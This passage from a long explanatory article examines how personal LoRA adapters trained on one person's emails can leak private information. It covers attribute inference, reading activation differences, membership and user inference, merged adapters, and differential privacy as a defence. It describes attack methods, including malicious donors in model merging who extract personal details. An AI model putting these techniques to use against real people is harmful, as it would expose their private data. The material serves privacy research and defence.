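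When the adapters were trained to predict the whole conversation, the estimates were off by an average of 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the true share. For a Llama-3 adapter, 500 generated texts were enough to bring the error below two points. Asking the model what share of the patients in its training data were female was much less accurate, with errors of up to 23 points.

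The estimates were also much worse for adapters trained to predict only the doctor's replies. For Llama-3, the average errors were 24, 6 and 14 points at true shares of 30%, 50% and 70%. Their training taught these adapters little about how patients describe themselves, so the patients they invented largely reflected the base model, which made 63% of its invented patients female before any tuning. Marek's adapter is trained to predict all of her text, so the more accurate estimates are the relevant ones for her.

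An attacker with similar data can recover some of the lost accuracy. For each base model, Huang and colleagues trained 35 to 42 adapters of their own on data with known shares of women and recorded how often each adapter used certain words. They then trained a second program to estimate the share from those frequencies. For the Llama-3 adapters trained only on replies, this reduced the error to 8 percentage points when the true share was 30% and to 11 points when it was 70%, but raised it from 6 to 7 points when the true share was 50%.

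They also estimated how common three kinds of medical problem were in a set of 50,000 conversations. Mental disorders made up 5.1% of the set, and the estimates from adapters trained on whole conversations were off by 0.6 to 1.9 points. Questions about childbirth made up 10.6%, and the estimates were off by 4.6 to 7.0 points. The untuned models rarely wrote about childbirth, and tuning only partly corrected this, so the method can badly underestimate how common a subject is if the base model rarely writes about it.

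The insurer in the earlier example uses the same method on one person. Huang and colleagues' results make it plausible that the tuned model would mention snack times and test strips about as often as Marek does, if she mentions them regularly. But fifty messages are too few to estimate that rate well. If three of them mention test strips, the true rate could be from about 1% to 17% (at 95% confidence). With 60 out of 1,000 messages, the range narrows to about 5% to 8%. The insurer should also give the base model the same prompts, to see how often it mentions test strips when writing as an invented teacher.

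Huang and colleagues estimated proportions within a large group, and they could check their answers against labels on the training conversations. Even with an accurate count of snack times, the insurer would still have to infer a diagnosis that Marek never wrote down. She might be caring for a diabetic child, or one pupil in her class might need the snacks. The experiment doesn't measure how often such guesses are right.

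### Reading the change inside the model

An attacker who has the weights can also look for the subject of the training text without waiting for it to appear in the model's output. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes one way to do this. It covers 33 models tuned for narrow purposes, built on base models of 1 to 32 billion weights and trained, for example, on false facts about baking cakes or on risky financial advice.

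The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model before and after tuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted the old activations from the new ones for the first five tokens and averaged the differences over all the texts. They then converted the average difference into the words it most resembled. For one model trained on the false baking facts, these words included "Culinary" and "masterful", although the web texts had nothing to do with cakes. The researchers also scaled up the difference and added it to the activations while the model was writing. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the baking model wrote something like the heading of a baking manual.

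To test whether these hints were informative, the researchers gave them to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had been tuned for. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, this agent did more than twice as well at naming the general purpose and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The trace seems to come from whatever all the training texts have in common. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, although in some cases the model then learned its intended subject less well. Marek's emails cover many subjects, so the average difference might show only that they are about a school. An adapter trained on posts to a support group for one illness would be more like the models in the study.

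In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a second adapter that, when added to a tuned model, makes it describe what the tuning changed. They first made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which caused the model to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when a message began with the right code. They trained the describing adapter on 4,660 of these, pairing each with the question "What topic were you trained on?" and the correct answer.

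On the remaining 100, its answers scored 4.76 on a five-point scale of closeness to the true topic. An attacker who asked the model twenty ordinary questions without knowing the code scored 1.38. The method also worked on adapters of higher rank than those in its training examples. In another experiment, each adapter was trained on 100 invented news stories about one event, and a describing adapter recovered the headline better than any simpler method the researchers tried.

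In principle, somebody could train a describing adapter to answer "What illness does the writer have?" They would need thousands of example adapters for the same base model, each trained on the writing of a real or invented person whose illness they knew. It is unclear whether the describing adapter would work on adapters trained on real emails. Goel and colleagues' adapters each had one clear topic or event, and a describing adapter trained for one of their two experiments was practically useless for the other.

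### Traits that show in style

Marek writes about snack times and test strips, but her age or home region might show only in how she writes, for example in a dialect word or an old-fashioned way of closing a letter. Evidence that a tuned model reproduces clues from her subject matter doesn't establish whether it also reproduces clues from her style.

The output experiments mostly concern subject matter. Huang and colleagues removed conversations where the patient's sex was unclear, and the words that best revealed the share of women included "female", "her" and "his". Their method therefore recovered facts the conversations stated or strongly implied. Most of the signal in Rane's output experiment came from the meaning of the generated answers. Neither study tested whether someone could guess a writer's age from spelling or sentence length.

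Since an adapter is trained to learn Marek's style, a faithful imitation should keep some of these clues. A less faithful one could mislead an analyst by removing clues or adding false ones. The base model might correct spelling mistakes that would have hinted at Marek's schooling. It might also add habits it associates with teachers in general, which the analyst would then wrongly attribute to her.

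A direct test would need many writers whose age, region and other traits the researchers know. For each writer, the researchers would collect real emails left out of the training set, along with the tuned and base models' responses to the same prompts. A human or machine analyst would guess the traits from each of the three sets without knowing its source. If guesses from the tuned model's messages were about as accurate as those from the real emails, the adapter would have preserved the clues to those traits. If they were no better than guesses from the base model's messages, the adapter would have added nothing the analyst could use.

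The researchers would also have to keep the subject matter the same across writers, perhaps by having every model write about the weather or a late train. Otherwise an analyst could guess that Marek is a teacher because the messages mention pupils, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the guess to writing style.

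## Studies of adapters made for single users

Researchers have trained many adapters on one person's text, usually to see how well they predict that person's choices and wording, but have much less often measured what these adapters leak. In *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) survey privacy in assistants that keep learning about one user, drawing on 180 sources. They know of nine studies that directly test a protection for what such an assistant retains about its user. All nine concern the notes the assistant stores, not adapters. The survey's comparison excludes studies that only try to extract data, so it is a better guide to defences than to attacks.

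### The LaMP user histories

Most papers on per-user adapters use LaMP, a public benchmark for personalization. It contains a history of each user's past items and tests whether a model handles new items the way that user would. The film taggers, tweet writers and product reviewers in Tan and colleagues' 2024 experiments come from LaMP. *PRISP* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2026) and *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) report quite different average history lengths for the same six tasks.

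| What the model has to produce | Items per user, Park and colleagues | Items per user, Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two papers a researcher cited | 147 | 84 |
| One of 15 tags for a film | 37 | 87 |
| A star rating for a review | 361 | 185 |
| A headline for a news article | 156 | 205 |
| A title for a research abstract | 144 | 88 |
| A tweet in the user's style | 77 | 16 |

The averages probably differ because the papers select different users. A few users also have very long histories. Among the film taggers in Song and colleagues' paper, the standard deviation of history length is 190 items, more than twice the average.

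These histories are a poor substitute for a private mailbox. They consist mostly of reviews, articles, abstracts and tweets, which people wrote for the public and which seldom contain private details such as door codes. They can also be much shorter. An average history of 16 tweets has fewer than 300 words, while Marek's 600 emails have about 60,000 tokens. In every task except the tweet task, the adapters learn to produce short answers such as a tag or a ten-word headline.

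The benchmark's scores don't measure leakage either. They measure tagging accuracy, errors in predicted star ratings, and word overlap between a generated headline or tweet and the one the user wrote. Because the test items aren't in the training data, a high score shows that an adapter has learned something general about the user, but not whether it could reproduce the user's old tweets.

### Claims of privacy by design

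Several of these papers claim a privacy benefit from the way their systems handle data. Park and colleagues start with an adapter that a separate network generates from a written description of the task. They then adjust part of it in a single pass over the user's ten most recent items. They call the method "privacy issue-free by design" because it uses no adapters or task data from other users.

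This argument concerns only other people's data. The owner's ten items still change the weights, so somebody who obtains the file might learn something about the owner, although one pass over ten items gives the model little chance to memorize them. Park and colleagues do identify a real problem with the usual two-stage recipe. Its first stage trains the base model on many users' data, so the shared model could leak their text even if nobody sees their personal adapters.

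Other systems reduce what they store for each user. Sui and colleagues replace the 4.19 million weights of a per-user adapter with eight numbers, which control components that all users share. At 32 bits each, they can hold at most 256 bits, about as much information as eight random ten-digit ID numbers, which is too little to hold Marek's emails. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, store a short learned prefix for each user, with 130 times fewer numbers than a per-user adapter.

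Both systems also consult features computed from the user's history whenever they answer. An attacker would therefore find less in the per-user weights but could look for the stored history. Song and colleagues turn a written summary of the user's habits into a vector, which they say the user's own device could compute. They argue that sending only this small vector leaks much less than sending the history. That seems likely for exact wording, but the argument is weaker for attribute inference because the vector has to describe the user's habits to be useful.

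### A remark about overfitting

Song and colleagues also tested whether a personalized model could still follow an instruction such as "write in a concise and formal way". They left ordinary per-user adapters out of this comparison because, they write, such adapters "tightly overfit the historical style" and the model stops responding to conflicting instructions.

They give this as a reason for the omission but report no measurement to support it. The training settings make it plausible for some users. The adapters had rank 8 and covered the query and value matrices, and they were trained for five passes at five times the learning rate used in Ilić and colleagues' membership experiments. With 16 items per update, an average headline writer's history gives about 65 updates, but an average tweet history gives only five, which is very little training to produce a tight fit.

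On new tweets, the per-user adapters had a word-overlap score of 0.498, compared with 0.497 for the untuned model. A gain this small could mean that the adapters overfitted or that they hardly learned anything.

An adapter can overfit a person's style without overfitting particular texts. Suppose Marek's adapter ends every message with "Warmest wishes from the goat house", even when a friend asks for a formal letter. It has overfitted her sign-off, but it may still be unable to reproduce any of her emails. Song and colleagues' remark is therefore better evidence that an adapter preserves clues to its writer's identity than that it stores the writer's text.

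### Adapters merged from several people

Someone who has written too little to train a good adapter can borrow from other people's adapters. In *Personalized Language Models via Privacy-Preserving Evolutionary Model Merging*, Kim, Shin and Kim (2025) tested PriME, a method in which donors agree to share their adapters but not their text. Kim and colleagues believe they were the first to run membership tests on merged personal adapters.

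They grouped LaMP users by the similarity of their histories, into up to 50 groups, and took the person with the longest history in each group as a donor. They trained an adapter for each donor in one to three passes. For each of 100 new users, they then picked the donors whose histories were most similar, usually three or five, and added up their weight changes:

ΔW_user = w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂ + w₃ΔW₃

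A search program chose values for w₁, w₂ and w₃, tested the merged adapter on the new user's history, and used the resulting score to choose better values. The score was the adapter's performance on that history minus an adjustable penalty for giving the same answers as the donors' own adapters.

Kim and colleagues then used the merged model's loss on an item's answer to test whether the item came from a donor's training data. The table shows the AUC for Llama-2-7B. Per-Pcs is an earlier method that merges pieces of donors' adapters.

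| Merged adapter | Film tags | Headlines | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-Pcs | 0.523 | 0.514 | 0.502 |
| PriME, no penalty | 0.539 | 0.462 | 0.512 |
| PriME, penalty setting of 2 | 0.507 | 0.408 | 0.498 |

Two newer Llama models gave similar results, with scores from 0.497 to 0.530 for Per-Pcs and from 0.400 to 0.524 for PriME. Most of these scores are close to what guessing would produce, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign of limited leakage.

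They also report that PriME cut the membership risk by 20.6% on headlines, from 0.514 to 0.408. But an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a score well below that isn't safer, because a tester who treated high loss as the sign of membership would get 0.592 instead of 0.408, which is further from 0.5 than any Per-Pcs score. The penalty can't be the whole reason for the low scores, since the headline AUC was already 0.462 without it. Perhaps the donors' headlines were harder to predict than the comparison headlines, in which case the test partly measured the choice of texts.

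The test was also weak. Plain loss did much worse than Ilić and colleagues' method on the same adapter, so a better test might still detect a leak. The scores do suggest that merging lightly trained adapters leaves no obvious trace of single items.

Kim and colleagues recommend using fewer donors partly because it exposes fewer people. With a single donor, however, the formula becomes ΔW_user = w₁ΔW₁, so the new user's adapter is the donor's adapter multiplied by a number, and anyone who receives it has essentially received the donor's file. A service might well choose this option, because using one donor worked about as well as merging three, with word-overlap scores on tweets of 0.523 and 0.520.

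Merging three donors' adapters doesn't always keep each one private. If a service gives three customers different mixtures of the same three adapters, anyone who has all three files and knows the proportions can solve for each donor's adapter, apart from rounding error.

The merged adapters could also imitate a donor closely. In an earlier version of the paper, Kim and colleagues report that PriME gave the same film tag as the most similar donor's adapter 58.5% of the time without the penalty and 52.0% with a strong penalty. Some of this agreement must come from both adapters getting the right answer. The headlines are stronger evidence of imitation. For an article on healthy food, the donor's adapter and the merged adapter wrote nearly identical headlines, both ending in "(PHOTOS)", while the adapter with a strong penalty wrote a different one.

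*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) merged adapters for subjects such as art and history, rather than for people, and tested whether the merged model's token probabilities distinguished questions on those subjects from questions on others. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was about 0.61 for both two-subject and three-subject merges, so adding a third adapter did not make the subjects harder to detect. Subjects may be easier to recognize than people, and the test doesn't distinguish training questions from new ones.

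A donor can also be the attacker. *Merger-as-a-Stealer*, a 2025 conference paper, describes an attacker who submits a malicious model for merging and then asks the merged model for particular personal details. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) reports that merging in a malicious model raised leakage of personal details by 3.9% and of membership (whether a given text was in the training data) by 17.4% on average. Both papers concern general-purpose models, but a pool that accepts adapters from strangers would give an attacker a similar opportunity.

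### Whether a person's writing was used at all

The donor tests ask about one item at a time. Someone may instead want to know whether a person contributed any text, without having any of the texts that person contributed. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, call this user inference. The tester collects m other texts by the same person and computes

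T = (1/m) × sum over the m texts of [log p_tuned(x) − log p_base(x)]

A high T means that tuning made this person's writing more probable in general. Record-level tests have to discount this increase, but user inference uses it as evidence. Preventing a model from memorizing individual emails may therefore do little to hide whose emails it was tuned on.

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo on text from some of the people in each dataset, then tried to distinguish those people from the ones they had left out. The AUC was 0.88 for 136 senders in the Enron emails, 0.66 for 2,839 news sites, each treated as one person, and 0.56 for 5,194 Reddit users. GPT-Neo's pretraining data overlapped with these datasets, and they argue that this made the test harder.

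The Enron result suggests that a tester could name few senders with confidence. The detection rate was 27.9% at a 5% false-alarm rate and 4.4% at a 1% rate. These percentages are consistent with a group of 68 senders, half of the total, which would make 4.4% three people.

A simplified analysis in the paper helps explain why some people are easier to detect. Let s be the person's share of the training data, P the distribution of that person's texts and Q the distribution of everyone else's. If the models learned these distributions perfectly, and the reference model had learned only Q, the expected value of T would satisfy

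log s + KL(P‖Q) < T ≤ s × χ²(P‖Q)

KL and χ² both measure how much P differs from Q. When a person supplies a tiny share of the data, the upper limit is usually close to zero and there is little to detect. A large share or unusual writing can raise the limit. Both factors helped the tester with the Enron senders, who each supplied a larger share of the data and whose emails contained distinctive names and addresses.

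Kandpal and colleagues added the same short phrase to all of a person's texts, like an email signature. Five shared tokens raised the test's AUC on news from 0.63 to 0.69, and ten raised it on Reddit from 0.56 to 0.65. For people with such a phrase in their news texts, using 5 texts per person instead of 100 lowered the AUC from 0.77 to nearly 0.5. The test worked no better on a model with ten times as many weights.

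Stopping training early helped little. On news data, the test reached 95% of its final AUC after 5% of the training. A model seems to learn what is typical of its contributors long before it finishes learning the task.

### Why the question matters for shared adapters

User inference is unnecessary for an adapter called "Ines Marek's emails", but it is useful when the name doesn't identify the writer. If Marek had uploaded a second adapter under a false name, the school could compute T for her emails and for those of other teachers. A clearly higher score for Marek would suggest that she was the writer. The school would need the comparison because an adapter trained on any teacher's emails would probably make all teachers' emails more likely.

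Learning that someone contributed training data can also reveal their membership in a private group. Kandpal and colleagues give the example of a model tuned only on text from people with a rare disease, where identifying a contributor reveals that person's diagnosis. Merged adapters can create a similar problem. PriME selects donors whose histories resemble the new user's, so learning that Marek was a donor to a particular person's adapter would suggest that the two have something in common.

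Combining many weak scores might give a stronger test of whether someone was a donor. Without its penalty, PriME had an AUC of 0.539 on single film tags. Averaging 100 items would raise the AUC to about 0.84 if each of a donor's items gave independent evidence and the scores followed two bell curves of equal width.

The gain from collecting more texts would probably be much smaller in practice. For news sites, Kandpal and colleagues' AUC was 0.62 with one article and 0.68 with 50, while the same calculation would have predicted about 0.98 with 50. Tuning makes some people's writing more probable to the model than others', even when none of them contributed to the training data, and collecting more texts from each person doesn't remove those differences.

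### Other people in the writer's emails

Marek's emails also quote colleagues and discuss pupils who don't know that the adapter exists. Unless she removes the quoted messages, training makes the model more likely to produce them, just as it does with her own sentences.

Marek's training file may also contain a colleague's writing. If quotations from one colleague make up 5% of the text, that is a much larger share than a typical Enron sender had. The median sender wrote 279 of 91,000 emails, or 0.3%, and the share would still be below 1% if only half the senders were in the training data. By Kandpal et al.'s analysis, it could be fairly easy to detect that the colleague's writing was in the file by using their other emails from the school's server.

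The result for people with only five texts gives little reassurance to someone Marek quoted five times, because five articles are almost nothing in a collection of hundreds of thousands, while five quotations are a noticeable part of 600 emails. The experiment reduced a person's number of texts and their share of the data at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more.

A pupil who is mentioned in the training text but wrote none of it faces a different risk. User inference needs samples of the pupil's writing and can't reveal anything about emails that only discuss the pupil. But anyone who knows the pupil's name can put it in a prompt and see what the model adds. Segal and colleagues recovered ID numbers from names this way, though they had trained the adapter to memorize the numbers.

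### How a personal adapter differs from the tested ones

The best measurements of recognition and recall come from adapters trained on news articles, medical records and invented ID numbers. A personal adapter differs from these in several ways, not all of which increase leakage.

Ilić and colleagues found that single texts were easier to recognize when the training set was smaller, but a smaller set also means fewer updates for the same number of passes. At 16 texts per update, three passes take about 114 updates for Marek's 600 emails and 1,875 for 10,000 texts. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether Marek's adapter would leak more or less than one trained on more texts for the same number of passes.

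Training with more passes over the same text points clearly towards more leakage, since Ran and colleagues found training texts far easier to recognize after ten passes than after three. Song and colleagues used five passes for their per-user adapters.

Repeated names and addresses are more likely to leak than details that appear once. Bossy and colleagues found this for recitation of medical records, and Kandpal and colleagues found, using inserted phrases, that repetition also makes the writer easier to identify.

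**Quoted and forwarded messages** may also increase leakage, because each copy trains the model on the same words again. In Kandpal and colleagues' news data, 11% of the articles had an exact duplicate from the same site. Removing the duplicates lowered the AUC for recognizing a site from 0.657 to 0.591.

Short messages are harder to identify confidently as training data with a membership test, but the model can still complete a phone number that appears in one.

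Training only on one person's writing should make that person easier to recognize. The effect on tests of whether a particular email was in the training data is harder to predict. If Marek's emails all resemble each other, the extra increase for the ones she trained on may stand out more than it would among texts by many authors. But if she often reuses whole sentences, an email she left out could look like one she trained on.

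## Differential privacy and other provable protections

A failed attack doesn't prove that an adapter is safe, because a better attack may succeed later. Differential privacy adds randomness to the training to provide a mathematical guarantee that limits every possible attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

### The definition

Take a set of texts D and a second set D′ that differs from it by one text, added or removed. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible adapters,

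Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For example, D could be Marek's 600 emails and D′ the same emails without the one about the goat. S could be the set of adapters for which a membership test flags the goat email. The probability on the left is then the test's detection rate, and the one on the right is its false-alarm rate. The detection rate can be at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ.

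The table shows the best results any test could achieve on average if δ is small enough to ignore. The highest possible AUC is e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | e^ε | Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 0.731 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% | 0.982 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

Researchers often use an ε of 8 for language models. At that value, the differential privacy guarantee alone rules out almost no leakage, though the actual leakage may be far below the limit it sets.

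The other number, δ, should be far below one divided by the number of texts, because a procedure that publishes one of Marek's 600 emails at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/600.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing the adapter further without going back to the emails. The guarantee therefore also covers copies of the adapter, merged models and any text they generate. Without private training, generated text has no such protection. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) trained a second model on text generated by a fine-tuned model, and could use the second model to detect which planted texts the first had been trained on.

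Privacy losses from repeated training also add up. If Marek's phone updated her adapter every night on the same emails, with ε = 1 each time, simple addition would give a total of ε = 30 after 30 nights.

### Training an adapter with added noise

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) used it with LoRA, where only the matrices A and B need noise because the base model's weights don't change. One training step works like this:

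1. The program picks a random batch of texts.
2. For each text separately, it computes the gradient, a list with one number per trained weight that shows how the loss would change with that weight.
3. It clips the gradients. If a gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is above a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every entry, and divides by the batch size b. The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
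5. It uses the result to update A and B.

The noisy average gradient is

g = (1/b) × [sum of gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

where gᵢ is the gradient of text i and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. If the goat email has a gradient of length 5 and C is 1, the program multiplies that gradient by 0.2. Without clipping, a single strange email could change the weights by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it.

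Each step reveals a little about the texts, so a program called a privacy accountant keeps track of the total. The calculation is simplest when every step uses all the texts. For T steps,

ρ = T/(2σ²) and ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With δ = 0.00001, ε = 1 requires a ρ of about 0.021, so 100 steps require a σ of about 49. Choosing batches at random reduces the noise needed per step, because an attacker can't know which steps used a particular text.

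### Why 600 emails make the noise costly

The noise has to be large enough to hide any one email, however many others there are. So with more emails, the useful part of the sum grows while the noise stays the same.

The clipped gradients of n texts can add up to a length of at most nC in one step, or TnC over T steps. The noise points in a random direction each time, so after T steps its length is only about σC√(Tp), where p is the number of trained weights. Dividing the second by the first and substituting for σ gives

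noise / largest possible signal = √p / (n√(2ρ))

The number of training steps cancels out of the ratio of noise to signal. For a rank-8 adapter with 4.19 million weights and ε = 1, the noise from training on 600 emails would be about 17 times as long as the largest possible signal. With 10,000 texts, the two would be about equal. For the 600 emails, the ratio would fall to 2.4 at ε = 8 and rise to about 160 at ε = 0.1.

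The adapter may still learn something at a ratio of 17, because the noise is spread over millions of directions while the signal may be concentrated in a few. But real gradients partly cancel each other, so the signal is weaker than this calculation assumes.

The formula also suggests that using fewer weights would reduce the noise. A rank-1 adapter has an eighth as many weights as a rank-8 adapter, so its noise vector would be shorter by a factor of 2.8. Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, likewise conclude from theory and experiments that lower ranks suit private training better.

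### An address in 40 messages

The guarantees discussed so far protect individual messages. If Marek's home address appears in 40 of her emails, removing one of them leaves the other 39, so a guarantee for a single message provides little assurance that the address is protected.

The rule for a group of k messages, which Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA and Privacy*, use in one of their proofs, is

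ε for the group ≤ kε and δ for the group ≤ k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ

With ε = 1 and k = 40, the address has an ε of 40, and e^40 is about 2 × 10¹⁷. If δ is 0.00001 for a single message, the second formula gives the address a δ far above 1. Since a probability can't exceed 1, these values guarantee no protection for the address.

Mitchell and colleagues use a measure, μ, that compares the attacker's task to deciding which of two bell curves a number came from. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and their centers are μ apart. In the example with 100 steps and σ = 49, μ is √100/49, or about 0.2, for one message, so no test with a 1% false alarm rate could detect that message more than 1.7% of the time. For 40 messages, μ can be 40 times as large, about 8.2, which would allow a nearly perfect test.

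This is a worst case, and a real attack might fail to find the address. Marek could check by planting a made-up address in 40 messages and trying to recover it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend repeating planted text, since repeating real data would expose it further. To protect the address itself at ε = 1, she would need an ε of about 0.025 per message, which takes roughly 40 times as much noise.

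The same arithmetic allows a privately trained adapter to imitate her. Her style runs through all 600 emails, so protecting each email separately does little to hide it. But the training treats a habit she wants the adapter to learn the same way as an address she wants to keep out.

### Why person-level privacy rules out imitation

Person-level privacy treats everything one person wrote as a single unit. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) recommends it for models trained on many users' text, because it protects everyone equally, no matter how many texts each person contributed.

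For an adapter trained only on Marek's emails, person-level differential privacy would require training to produce nearly the same range of adapters from anyone else's emails. Suppose 1,000 people write so differently that an adapter can sound like at most one of them. If an adapter is trained on some other person's emails, its chances of sounding like each of the 1,000 add up to at most 1, so the average is at most 1 in 1,000. Under person-level privacy, training on the right person's emails instead could raise each chance by a factor of at most e^ε (ignoring δ). At ε = 1, an adapter would sound like its own writer at most 0.27% of the time on average.

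A large ε avoids this conclusion only by giving up the protection. At ε = 8, the limit allows good imitations of 1,000 writers, but also nearly perfect identification.

### Shared parts and personal parts

The argument assumes that an attacker can see the personal adapter. If only its owner uses it, the guarantee can cover what other people see and exclude the owner's copy. This is called joint differential privacy. *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (2023) protects each person's data from everyone else but lets people compute with their own data without adding noise.

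Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, show how this could work. They write the weights for person i as

wᵢ = U × vᵢ

The matrix U is the same for everyone, and vᵢ is a short list of numbers for one person. In each round, everyone fits their own vᵢ to some of their data and uses other data to compute a gradient for U. A server clips these gradients, averages them, adds noise and updates U. After the last round, the server publishes U, and each person fits a final vᵢ that they never share.

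The noise needed in the average to protect each person is inversely proportional to the number of people, so a service with a million users could add much less than one with a thousand. Each user then has to train only a few personal numbers, which takes less data than training a complete set of weights. Snedeker and colleagues prove their main error bound for linear regression, under strong assumptions about the data, so it doesn't predict how well a language model would imitate someone.

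Still, existing systems have a similar structure. Tan and colleagues' two-stage method first trains a shared model on data from many users, and Sui and colleagues store only eight numbers per user alongside shared components. A provider could train the shared parts with person-level privacy, which would address Park and colleagues' concern that a shared model could leak other users' text.

*Sample-Efficient Personalization* (2022) uses the same arrangement, in which a central program publishes a shared matrix and users keep their personal parts. This would suit Marek if her adapter stayed on her phone. If she uploads it to a public hub or lets strangers query it, she exposes the personal part, which the guarantee doesn't cover. She could train that part with record-level privacy, but facts like the repeated address would remain exposed.

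### What private training did to Llama-2

Ran and colleagues repeated their LoRA-Leak experiments with private training at three values of ε. The table shows the loss on unseen texts and the AUC of the best membership test for Llama-2. They call the loss figures perplexity, but their formula computes average loss, and one value is below 1, which is impossible for perplexity.

| Dataset | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, ε = 10 | Loss, ε = 1 | Loss, ε = 0.1 | AUC, ordinary | AUC, private |
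|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 1.098 | 1.223 | 1.256 | 1.969 | 0.765 | 0.527–0.539 |
| OAsst | 1.041 | 1.080 | 1.093 | 1.255 | 0.721 | 0.510–0.525 |
| MedQA | 0.950 | 1.090 | 1.134 | 1.473 | 0.775 | 0.515–0.527 |

With private training, the tests performed close to chance even at ε = 10. On AG News, the increase in loss at that setting corresponds to a rise in true perplexity from about 3.0 to 3.4. At ε = 0.1, perplexity reached 7.2, but the tests did hardly any worse than at ε = 10.

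Training took 7 times as long on OAsst, 11 times on MedQA and 31 times on AG News. If the same factors applied, the shortest phone training run that Geyko and colleagues reported would take 12 to 54 hours instead of 1.74. Ran and colleagues conclude that the loss of quality and the extra computation make private training impractical.

These datasets had 8,000 or 10,000 texts, so 600 emails would probably suffer more at the same ε.

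Other studies of differentially private training report mixed results. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DP-SGD worked well with the smaller models it tested, from the Pythia and Gemma families, but poorly with Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. Dadsetan and Rudzicz argue that, at a fixed privacy level, scores on established language benchmarks have largely stopped improving, so they looked for a way to reach the same scores faster. They found that the privacy noise inflates the weaker directions in the gradient matrix, and that partly correcting this made training considerably faster on models with up to four billion weights. The correction uses only the noisy gradient, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Their tasks were classifying text and turning tables into sentences, so the results may not carry over to imitating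 a writer.

### Stronger tests of private adapters

Ran and colleagues' results at ε = 10 could mean that the adapters leaked almost nothing, or that the tests were too weak to detect the leak. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, compared a simple test with a much stronger one. (The first author is a real researcher who happens to share the fictional teacher's surname.)

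The simple test used the base model as its reference. The stronger test used a shadow model trained in the same way as the target but on a different part of the same dataset. The table shows the AUC for LoRA adapters on a Pythia model with one billion weights.

| Training data | Stronger test: no privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 | Simple test: no privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
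| Enron emails | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Chat dialogues (SAMSum) | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| German Wikipedia | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

At ε = 8, the simple test detected almost no leakage, but the stronger test had an AUC of up to 0.74. So an AUC near 0.5 from a simple test is weak evidence that private training has stopped the leak.

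At ε = 8, the emails and code leaked more than the other two datasets. Both resemble the text Pythia was pretrained on, and they leaked about as much whether the model had seen the exact texts in pretraining or only similar ones. Marek, Rossi and colleagues conclude that practical protection may require an ε below 0.1.

A valid guarantee at ε = 0.1 limits the average AUC to 0.525, yet the stronger test scored 0.66 on the German Wikipedia adapter and up to 0.80 on some fully fine-tuned models. Choosing the best test settings after seeing the results could have raised these scores, or the two groups of texts may have differed in some other way. The training may also have failed to meet the stated ε. The same problems could affect the scores at ε = 8, so those scores are better evidence that the simple test misses leaks than of the exact amount of leakage.

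LoRA also did well compared with other methods. On the GitHub data, a private adapter had an AUC of 0.60, while private full fine-tuning had an AUC of 0.83 at the same prediction quality. The LoRA adapters also resisted attempts to extract planted secrets, with and without private training.

Another kind of audit estimates the smallest ε that could explain an attack's success. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) tried this on GPT-2 models trained on Enron emails with differential privacy, at a stated ε of 4 or 8. Most audits of full fine-tuning gave an estimate above 1, but audits of LoRA often didn't, so the researchers dropped LoRA from that part of the study. A low estimate may mean that the adapter leaks less or that the audit isn't sensitive enough.

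### The claim that LoRA is private by itself

Marek wouldn't need DP-SGD if LoRA already added enough randomness. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi (2024) argue that one version of LoRA does, in *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (earlier titled *Low-Rank Adaptation Secretly Imitates Differentially Private SGD*).

In that version, A keeps its random starting values and training changes only B. If G is the gradient for the complete weight matrix, each step changes the matrix by an amount proportional to GAᵀA instead of G, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. This can be written as

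GAᵀA = G + G(AᵀA − I)

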